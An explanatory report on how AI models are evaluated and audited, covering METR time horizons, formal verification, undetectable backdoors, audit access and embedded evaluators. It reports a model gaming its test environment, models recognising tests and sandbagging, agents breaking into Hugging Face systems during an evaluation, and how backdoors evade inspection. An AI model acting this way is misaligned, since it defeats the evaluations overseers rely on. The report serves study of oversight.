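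Expert mathematicians had reviewed FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Its maker, Epoch AI, had second reviewers check a random sample and estimated that about 1 problem in 20 had an error. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch released a corrected version in June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338. The first estimate was far too low because the second reviewers failed to recognise errors in the problems they checked, and random sampling can't correct for that.

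Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the correction, but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. The stable ranking will reassure someone choosing between two models, but it is less help to a regulator who has written a particular score into a rule, because a model could cross that threshold when the answer key changes.

Epoch keeps all but 12 of FrontierMath's problems private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the answers. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to a subset of it, so the secrecy doesn't apply equally to all developers. Anyone can audit SWE-bench Pro's public tasks, but any developer can also train on them.

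### How evaluators fit a time horizon

A percentage on a benchmark is hard to relate to anything outside it, and it does little to distinguish models once most of them score close to 100%. METR instead estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model can complete with a given probability. It measures length by how long a skilled person takes. A 50% horizon of two hours means METR predicts that the model has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes such a person two hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works, which may be a few minutes or all day.

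METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity (METR (2026) enlarged it from 170 in January). It pays professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed, or uses an expert's estimate where it has no reliable times. Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR records every attempt as a success or a failure. It fits this curve to the results:

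P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed results most likely. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of 30-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. If β is 0.5 instead, the curve is flatter and the 80% horizon falls to seven and a half minutes, while the 50% horizon stays at two hours.

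To get an interval, METR repeatedly draws new samples from its own data (families of similar tasks, then tasks, then attempts) and refits the curve each time. The intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) identifies the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of almost 12 hours on the full suite, but about 7 hours without the publicly available tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that most of the difference came from a few tasks that the model happened to be very good at.

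The shape of the fitted curve can also make a model's horizon fall when its results improve. When METR recalculated the horizon as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, it fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve predicts more success on long tasks. The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts come within about a factor of three of a task's true length.

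OpenAI let METR test GPT-5.6 Sol before release in June 2026, and the result depended mostly on how METR scored cheating. The model exploited faults in the test environment or used forbidden strategies more often than any public model METR (2026) had evaluated with its usual harness.

| How METR scored cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
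| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the suite's reliable range |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, is so high because leaving out the cheating attempts left no data for several of the longest tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as robust, and they arguably measure different things. Scoring cheating as failure shows what the model achieved within the rules. But if a regulator is worried about a model getting around controls, cheating is evidence of ability and shouldn't be scored as failure.

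METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, rather than on the measurement it had set out to make.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR published a larger set of measurements, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week,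 and that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every 3.6 months.

Such figures may overstate what models can do in ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and most have answers that a program can check, and METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from usage data published by OpenAI and Google that the tasks models manage in real research are much shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart imply. Forecasts are also uncertain. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four plausible growth curves to METR's results and finds that they match past results equally well but give very different predictions.

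### Models that recognise tests

All of these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. But a language model may pick up clues that it is being tested, such as an artificial scenario or an unusually tidy set of files, and respond differently. It might behave better than usual on a safety test, or perform below its ability on a test of dangerous abilities. Researchers call the latter *sandbagging*.

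Suppose a safeguard depends on the model's judgement and fails in 2% of real uses. The model detects that it is being tested in nine trials out of ten, and the safeguard never fails in those trials. The failure rate in testing will be 0.2%, and an evaluator who runs 300 trials will see no failures about 55% of the time. She will infer a rate below 1%, when the true rate is 2%. Running 100,000 trials would not correct the error, because it would only estimate the 0.2% testing rate more precisely.

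There is evidence that models recognise tests. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* relates OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of "evaluation awareness" than GPT-6 Astra, and adds that the older model was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without any sign of it in its written reasoning. Rates based on what a model writes down are therefore likely to be too low. The calculation above also needs to know how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test, which these rates don't measure.

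This makes good results harder to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI caught and reported it, since this suggested OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. If later models misbehaved much less, METR writes, it might become more concerned, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. It thinks nobody can tell whether they have from ordinary tests before release, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

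### What a regulator may conclude

If a model succeeds even once at a task that tests for a dangerous ability, and an examiner confirms that the task was sound and that the model didn't simply copy a known answer, that is enough to show the ability exists, whatever the margin of error on the overall score. It doesn't show that the ability would lead to harm outside the test, which is again a question of construct validity, but a regulator would have reasonable grounds to require safeguards or more realistic tests.

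When a model fails to demonstrate the ability, the result shows only that it didn't succeed on those tasks, with that harness and that amount of effort. A better harness may change the result without any further training, so the regulator should treat a safety pass as provisional and base its conclusion on the unfavourable end of the interval. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, had a horizon of between 75 and 350 minutes. It judged the model low-risk for two specific dangers, the automation of AI research and models that escape and copy themselves, partly because it was a small step beyond a model METR had already assessed. A regulator can check that kind of claim by asking whether a model at the upper end, with a horizon of nearly six hours, would be dangerous in either way. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the upper end was 40 hours even under METR's standard scoring, and the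 other two methods gave no useful upper limit.

In tests of safeguards, by contrast, a single failure proves that the safeguard can fail. If it fails once in 300 trials, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.06% to 1.9%. If it never fails, the regulator can say that the rate is probably below 1% for inputs like those in the test, provided the model behaves the same way outside tests.

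The regulator also has to consider who controls the report. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published summary. METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. It also says the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

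## Proving that a model will behave as required

A proof covers every input in a defined set, while a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. A proof therefore doesn't depend on whether the test inputs resembled real use or whether the model could recognise a test. The person who wants the proof must specify exactly the network with its final weights, the set of inputs, and the property the outputs must have. If the developer later changes the weights, the proof no longer applies.

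### Bounding each layer's outputs

A neural network verifier is a program that starts with the range of values each input can take and works out the range each layer can produce, layer by layer, through to the output. For example, an engineer might want to prove that the output of a small network never exceeds 1.5. The network has two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1. Its first layer computes a − b and b − a and replaces any negative result with zero (an operation called ReLU), and the output is the sum of the two resulting values.

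Each first-layer result lies between 0 and 1, so the simplest bound on the output is 2, which is too loose. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If a is at most 0.5, the first result is at most 0.5, and if a is at least 0.5, the second result is at most 0.5. The output is therefore at most 1.5 in both cases, and since they cover every input, the proof is finished. If the engineer had claimed that the output never exceeds 0.9, the search would have found a counterexample, such as a = 1 and b = 0.

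The best tools combine these two steps, bounding and splitting, and their bounds also track how each result depends on the inputs. They can still run out of time. A ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, so a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300 combinations of these states, and the verifier has to rule out nearly all of them many at a time.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which the organisers ran eleven teams' verifiers on the same set of problems. The table lists some of the competition's networks, which the tools could not always verify.

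| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The controller keeps a simulated drone stable |
| Sentence classifier | About 4,000 | Paraphrases of a question get the same label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Turn advice obeys ten rules |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives a shift of up to 1/255 in every pixel value |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | The label survives small pixel changes |
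| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 of the 3,373 properties in the main track and found counterexamples to another 1,182, settling about 94%. However, researchers had thought these problems might be solvable in minutes. The vision transformers tested use the same basic design as today's language models, but they had only two or three layers and correctly labelled about 60% of ordinary test images. Llama 3.1 405B has more than five million times as many parameters as these transformers.

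Training a network to be easy to verify also lowers its accuracy. One competition entry classified 83.5% of small colour images correctly. When each pixel value could change by at most 2/255, the verifier could prove that the label was correct and stable for only 66.0%. For a similar network and a limit of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

An outsider can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Checking a claim that no counterexample exists is harder, because verifiers have bugs. In a competition between verifiers, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect or unsupported results from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while chips round their results. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. An auditor would still need the model's weights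 to run most of these tools.

### Certifying a radius with random noise

*Randomized smoothing* can handle much larger classifiers because it only needs their answers. The user makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy, and accepts the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that this majority answer cannot change if someone alters the original image by less than

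R = s × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise, and p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the majority answer. A normally distributed quantity has probability p of being less than Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its average. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so with s = 0.5 the radius R is about 1.16.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which the alteration moves the image straight toward the boundary where the classifier's answer changes. An alteration of length d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by d/s standard deviations. The boundary starts 2.33 standard deviations away, so an alteration of length 1 moves the cloud two standard deviations closer, and about 63% of the copies still get the original answer. At length 1.16 the share falls to half, and the guarantee ends.

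Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.16 is enough to change one value from 0 to 1. A change spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a VGG16 image can alter each by only 0.003, less than one step on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

The user must estimate p by sampling, so the certificate is statistical. If about 690 noisy copies all get the same answer, the user can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99. The sample is fair because the user generates the noise. However, the classifier has to run hundreds of times for each image. More noise gives a larger radius but makes the image harder to recognise, and a stable answer may still be wrong.

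### Stating the property

Robustness to small changes in an image has a clear specification. The input set might be every image whose pixel values all lie within 1/255 of the original, and the property might be that "stop sign" keeps the highest score. A program can check whether a given image meets each condition.

Nobody knows how to write "does not help build a weapon" in this form. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier limited to querying the model may have to try them all. A proof is therefore practical only when a compact rule describes the inputs and the verifier can use it. The output is even harder to specify, because whether an answer helps depends on what the reader already knows, has learned elsewhere and intends to do. The same explanation of how a disease spreads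 could help a nurse or an attacker.

When a program cannot check a requirement directly, researchers can substitute a related property that it can check. EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and the sentence classifier in the competition is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to one. A language model converts the question and a set of paraphrases into lists of 30 numbers, one for each sentence. The verifier then tries to prove that the classifier gives the right label to every point in a box enclosing those lists. Even if the proof succeeds, a user may phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box, or the chatbot may recognise the question and still lie. The proof could be useful evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use, but the argument would need other evidence for the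 rest of the chatbot.

### Backdoors that inspectors cannot find

A dishonest developer creates a different problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model with a *backdoor* that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by altering it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. The paper proves that such backdoors can escape two kinds of inspection.

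| | Black-box theorem | White-box theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector's access | Queries only | The weights, training data and random numbers used in training |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Random Fourier feature models, and certain networks with one hidden layer |
| Assumption | Nobody can feasibly forge digital signatures | Certain problems on lattices (regular grids of points) are hard, or, for the networks, finding a hidden cluster in a random graph is hard |
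| Result | The inspector cannot feasibly find any input on which the clean and backdoored models differ | The inspector cannot feasibly tell a clean model from a backdoored one |

In the black-box case, the backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid digital signature, which a tester without the key cannot forge. In the white-box case, the company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses.

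Goldwasser and colleagues prove the black-box theorem for classifiers, but the reasoning should carry over to models that write text, since it doesn't depend on what the backdoor does. If it does carry over, an auditor who can only query a language model cannot make enough queries to rule out a backdoor planted by a malicious developer. The white-box theorem does not cover today's language models, which have many trained layers, so it doesn't settle whether an auditor with the weights could find every backdoor in one. Neither theorem is evidence that a particular model has a backdoor, and inspectors may well find cruder backdoors than the theorems describe.

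If a verifier proves that no alteration within a certain distance changes the decision on an application, that proof still rules out any backdoor triggered by such an alteration to that application. But the white-box theorem limits how often a fast verifier can succeed. If a fast verifier could prove that clean models of these kinds were robust, its failure on the backdoored ones would reveal which models were backdoored, which the theorem rules out.

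*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a weaker attacker, who can influence the model only through the labels on poisoned training examples, cannot achieve the same secrecy. The model has to learn the rule for which inputs trigger the backdoor from those examples, so a defender with equally many examples can repeat the training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the model can't learn it either. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from such a defender.

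However, the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and an auditor may have none before something goes wrong. Kaneko's result also does not cover cases where the developer writes the backdoor directly into the weights or chooses the random numbers. This is a large exception, because in governance the developer is often the party being examined.

Goldwasser and colleagues consider several defences:

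- The auditor could supply the random numbers and require proof that the developer followed the training algorithm. This would cost much more than the training itself, and it works only if everyone agrees on the algorithm in advance.
- The customer could train the delivered model a little further, but the signature-based backdoor can survive this.
- The operator could add noise to each input, as in randomized smoothing. The operator would need to know how large the triggering alterations can be, and a developer who knows the noise level can plan around it.

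### Building a system around a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes designing AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee. This requires a *world model*, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable; and a *verifier*, which shows that the system meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as an upper limit on the yearly risk of an accident.

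The drone controller from the competition is a small example. Its world model is a small neural network trained to imitate how a drone moves in two dimensions. The specification requires the drone to be stable within a certain region, and the verifier checks this for every starting state in the region. A successful proof guarantees that the drone is stable as the network models it, but a real drone could still crash in a gust of wind that the model leaves out.

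Critics can therefore object that the proof moves the risk into the world model. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that accurate predictions do not guarantee that such a model is safe, because errors elsewhere, such as in observation or memory, can lead to unsafe decisions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes the approach in its research agenda but concedes that sound models of the physical world "remain challenging to construct". Critics can separately object that the specifications are missing, since even a perfect world model would not define which effects count as helping to build a weapon.

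Dalrymple and colleagues partly answer the first objection. The world model can leave out whatever doesn't affect the specification, and where the real behavior is uncertain, it can include more outcomes than could really happen, as a precaution. The drone's designer could allow for any wind up to a certain speed without predicting the weather. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) adds that researchers can already learn some world models whose errors they can measure, and proposes agents that detect and correct departures from their specifications while running.

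Supporters of such proofs can start with tasks whose requirements people can state. The Singapore document suggests turning some of what an AI system has learned into ordinary code and proving that code correct. It notes that a physicist can write down how to steer a rocket but not how he recognises his mother.

These replies are fairly convincing for a drone or a rocket but much weaker for a general chatbot, whose surroundings include its users. A cautious world model would have to include a user who misuses almost any answer, so only a chatbot that refuses nearly everything could pass.

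### AI-written proofs of ordinary software

Formal methods are advancing much faster for ordinary software than for AI models. Verifying a program requires writing a precise specification and proving that the program meets it. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes both as demanding immense human effort. Experts have nevertheless verified the seL4 operating system kernel and the CompCert C compiler.

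Language models are now taking over much of the second part. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that their mistakes matter little, because a small, trusted program checks each proof and rejects invalid ones. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an earlier stage, when Anthropic's Claude Code could complete many steps but needed an expert to manage it. By July 2026, Kan and Kan (2026) reported in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* that Claude Opus 4.7 had proved every statement they gave it, without an expert's help.

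Larger projects followed. Anthropic and the firm Theorem used Claude to prove that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries would not crash under stated conditions, according to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report. The work exposed an image decoder bug that ordinary tests had missed and that appears only with about 64 megabytes of input and over 2 gigabytes of memory. The guarantees cover only single-threaded programs in a simulated Linux environment. A Google DeepMind team verified the compiled code of the messaging app Signal's encryption library, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. The team's AI agents wrote 5.3 million lines to check the program's individual instructions and flagged 1% of the codebase for people to review.

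People still have to decide what the software should do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs by writing informal correctness arguments. It found all 21 when the researchers told it the rule the program was supposed to follow, and eight when it had to infer the rule. The sample is small, but the result suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the specification. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, adds that verified software can still surprise its designers once people use it.

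Proving code correct is also different from proving a model safe. Engineers could prove that the program running a language model multiplies every number correctly, but the model's weights could still lead it to give a harmful answer. Similarly, a zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation was done but not that its result is safe. Verification is more useful for the software around the model. For example, engineers could prove that a server never releases an answer its safety filter has flagged, or that an AI agent cannot open files outside one folder. The first guarantee would stop harmful answers only if the filter recognised them, which engineers would still have to test. The second would hold however the agent behaved, provided the specification covered every route to the files and the hardware worked as the proof assumed.

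## Letting outside examiners in without giving secrets away

An auditor needs a model's weights to run most neural network verifiers, but the developer has good reasons not to share them or other internal information. The auditor could leak the weights, usage logs contain customers' private conversations, and competitors would like to know how the developer trained the model. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some information relevant to the company's safety work would also be useful to malicious actors.

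The examiner has secrets too, such as test questions that the developer could train on. The developer's secrets can also leak through the examiner. METR disclosed that it had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### What each level of access can reveal

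*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies audits by how much the examiner can see. The table follows this scheme, except that it lists fine-tuning separately; the paper counts it as white-box access.

| Access | What the examiner can do | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black box) | Send inputs and read the outputs | Failures on inputs she thinks to try |
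| Output probabilities (grey box) | See how likely each possible next token was | Bad answers that the model rarely gives |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on her own examples | Abilities that safety training has hidden |
| Activations and weights (white box) | Observe and change the internal computation | Failures that are very hard to find by guessing, and what the model represents internally |
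| Documents and staff (outside the box) | Read code, data and internal test results, and interview employees | Shortcuts in development, and how the company responded to warnings |

Access to a model's output probabilities mainly saves examiners effort. If a model gives a dangerous one-token answer once in 1,000 attempts on average, an examiner who sees only its answers needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous one. An examiner who also sees the probabilities can read that 1-in-1,000 chance from a single query.

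With the weights, she can also calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and so search for failures systematically. Casper and colleagues give another example, in which an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. Queries alone only let her collect conversations in which it doesn't, but if she can see the model's internal activity, she can test whether a classifier can use it to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If the classifier can't, she has stronger evidence that the model won't treat them differently, although Casper and colleagues concede that these methods are still imperfect.

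Fine-tuning matters because a few examples can undo much of a model's safety training. ARC, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested GPT-4 before its release. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes ARC's warning that it would need to test the final version of the model and do its own fine-tuning to judge the risks reliably.

Even with complete access to a finished model, an outside examiner can miss many risks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where it runs a model. To review an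 Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR therefore used unpublished internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

Examiners also need time. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

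Documents are no substitute for access to the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because queries provide evidence about the particular system being audited. Queries also work on any kind of model and expose fewer secrets. The paper goes too far in treating the results as guaranteed to match behaviour in practice, since a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

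### Computing on secrets

*Secure multi-party computation* lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. For example, three developers might want to publish their total number of serious incidents while keeping their own counts private. They agree to keep only the last three digits of any sum. The first developer, with 12 incidents, splits its count into three random-looking numbers that add up to 12 under this rule, such as 417, 803 and 792 (which make 2,012). It keeps one and gives one to each of the others. The other two split and share their own counts in the same way.

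| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | True count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 417 | 803 | 792 | 12 |
| Developer B | 250 | 611 | 144 | 5 |
| Developer C | 968 | 77 | 985 | 30 |
| Column total, last three digits | 635 | 491 | 921 | 47 |

Each developer adds up the shares it holds and publishes the result. The three results sum to 2,047, so the total is 47. Two developers who collude can work out the third's count, but they could do that from the total anyway. The method doesn't stop a developer from entering a false count.

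Addition is fast because each party can do it alone. Multiplication generally requires the parties to exchange messages, and a large language model performs billions of multiplications for every token. The method is therefore practical for adding up incident counts but very slow for testing a large model when both its weights and the test questions must stay secret.

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer work on encrypted numbers. If it receives encrypted versions of 3 and 4, it can produce an encrypted 7 without learning any of the three numbers, and only the holder of the key can read the answer. An examiner could send encrypted test questions to a developer, who would run the model on them without being able to read them. But each operation takes far more work than it would on ordinary numbers, so the method is much too slow for routine tests of a large model.

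Trusted execution environments, also called *enclaves*, are much faster. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that lets an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's files:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test's code and questions.
2. The enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement identifying both.
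3. The developer and the auditor check that statement, then send in the model and the test in encrypted form.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result. The chip signs a statement linking the result to hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

They tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave ran on ordinary processors with little memory, so they compressed the model to four bits per weight. They also ran the compressed model without an enclave, and the uncompressed one on a graphics chip (GPU).

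| | Enclave | Same processors, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Score on MMLU, an exam-style test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

With 500 questions, the gap between the first two scores could easily be due to chance. The enclave version cost about 48 times as much as the GPU version, mostly because it had no GPU. The enclave itself reduced speed by only a tenth, but it needed a larger machine, which roughly doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves on GPUs to bring the total overhead down to perhaps five times, but they didn't build that version, and the GPU enclaves they considered could not yet spread a model over several chips. They say earlier work on enclave evaluations by OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, lacked generality and reproducibility.

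Both sides must trust the chip's maker, and a later section covers how enclaves fail. They could repeat the audit on several makers' chips so that the result doesn't depend on one company, but then a flaw in any of the chips could leak the model or the questions. The design also suits only tests that the auditor can write in advance, because if she could request any output from the enclave, she could request the weights.

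Supervised remote access gives an examiner more freedom. Casper and colleagues describe an interface through which she runs her own programs on a model that stays on the developer's servers. She might first write them using a mock model and mock data. The programs run at about normal speed, but someone has to check the results before they are released, because innocent-looking results can reveal weights. If a model only multiplies its input by one number, an examiner who sees 2 go in and 6 come out knows the weight is 3. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for settling disputes over individual requests. A developer can instead host the examiner in a secure room on its own premises, as nuclear plants host international inspectors.

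### Differential privacy and the single record

These tools protect data during a computation, but the result can still reveal some of it. If 1,000 users asked a chatbot about a certain illness, and the count without one named user is 999, anyone who sees both numbers knows that he asked.

*Differential privacy* limits such leaks by adding random noise to results. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

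P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so adding or removing one person's record can make any result at most 1.65 times as likely.

For a count, the standard method is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, whose probability density at x is proportional to e^(−|x|/b). One record can change a count by at most 1, so it changes the density of any published result by a factor of at most e^(1/b). Setting b = 1/ε gives the required guarantee, so b is 2 when ε = 0.5. With that much noise, a true total of 1,000 will be published as a number between 994 and 1,006 about 95% of the time, which is accurate enough for almost any policy.

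But an examiner often wants to find exactly one record. She may need to know whether a model ever helped a customer plan a particular attack, where the true count is 0 or 1 and noise of scale 2 hides most of the difference. If she initially thinks the two are equally likely, the published count can make her at most 62% sure that the record exists. No cleverer method can raise this limit, because it follows from the inequality. Repeating the question helps her but weakens the privacy guarantee. Ten such answers together have an ε of 5, which allows her odds to change by a factor of 148, so the data's owner has to limit the number of questions. Differential privacy is therefore useful for publishing statistics about how people use a model, but an incident investigator needs exact access to the logs.

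Developers can also train a model with differential privacy, by limiting how much each training example can change the weights and adding noise to every update. This weakens the model. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained this way, and reported that it performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Its privacy guarantee covers single passages of 1,024 tokens, so the model can still learn a fact that appears in many passages. Private training also makes it harder for an examiner to tell from the model's behaviour whether the developer trained it on a particular document.

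### Embedded evaluators

The largest developers have so far relied on contracts and vetted people. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to host outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. According to Anthropic, companies pledged in the accord to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

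The terms on which AI companies admit outside evaluators differ a lot. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic opened its offices to six METR employees in October. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need permission to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

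| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems, and approved staff | A handful of models and selected internal tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |
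| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions; no published results on internal-only models |

Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, a French news report. The METR team also can't share what it learns with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

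OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complains that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and thinks it may well satisfy the accord, but not the chief executive's stronger pledge.

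Two of the restrictions could hide important findings. If an employee told Apollo that a safety monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions. Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models, although Apollo argues for embedding evaluators partly because of the danger from models that companies use internally before release. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full report, but the public won't.

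### When contracts are enough

None of these arrangements depends on multi-party computation, homomorphic encryption or enclaves. A person on site who finds something unexpected in a log can ask the engineer who knows what happened, which a test written in advance can't do. Confidentiality agreements can also be enforced when both sides are subject to the same courts. When a developer cooperates with a domestic examiner, contracts and vetted people are probably enough, and they cost less than the technical tools.

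The technical tools are worth the extra effort when neither side can safely show its secrets to the other's staff. The clearest case is between rival states, but the same problem arises when a government has weapons-related test questions that it doesn't want the developer to see. Transluce, by contrast, will use devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides, so it has to trust OpenAI not to look at its tests. Outsiders can also check an enclave's signed result, whereas they have to take an embedded evaluator's report on trust.

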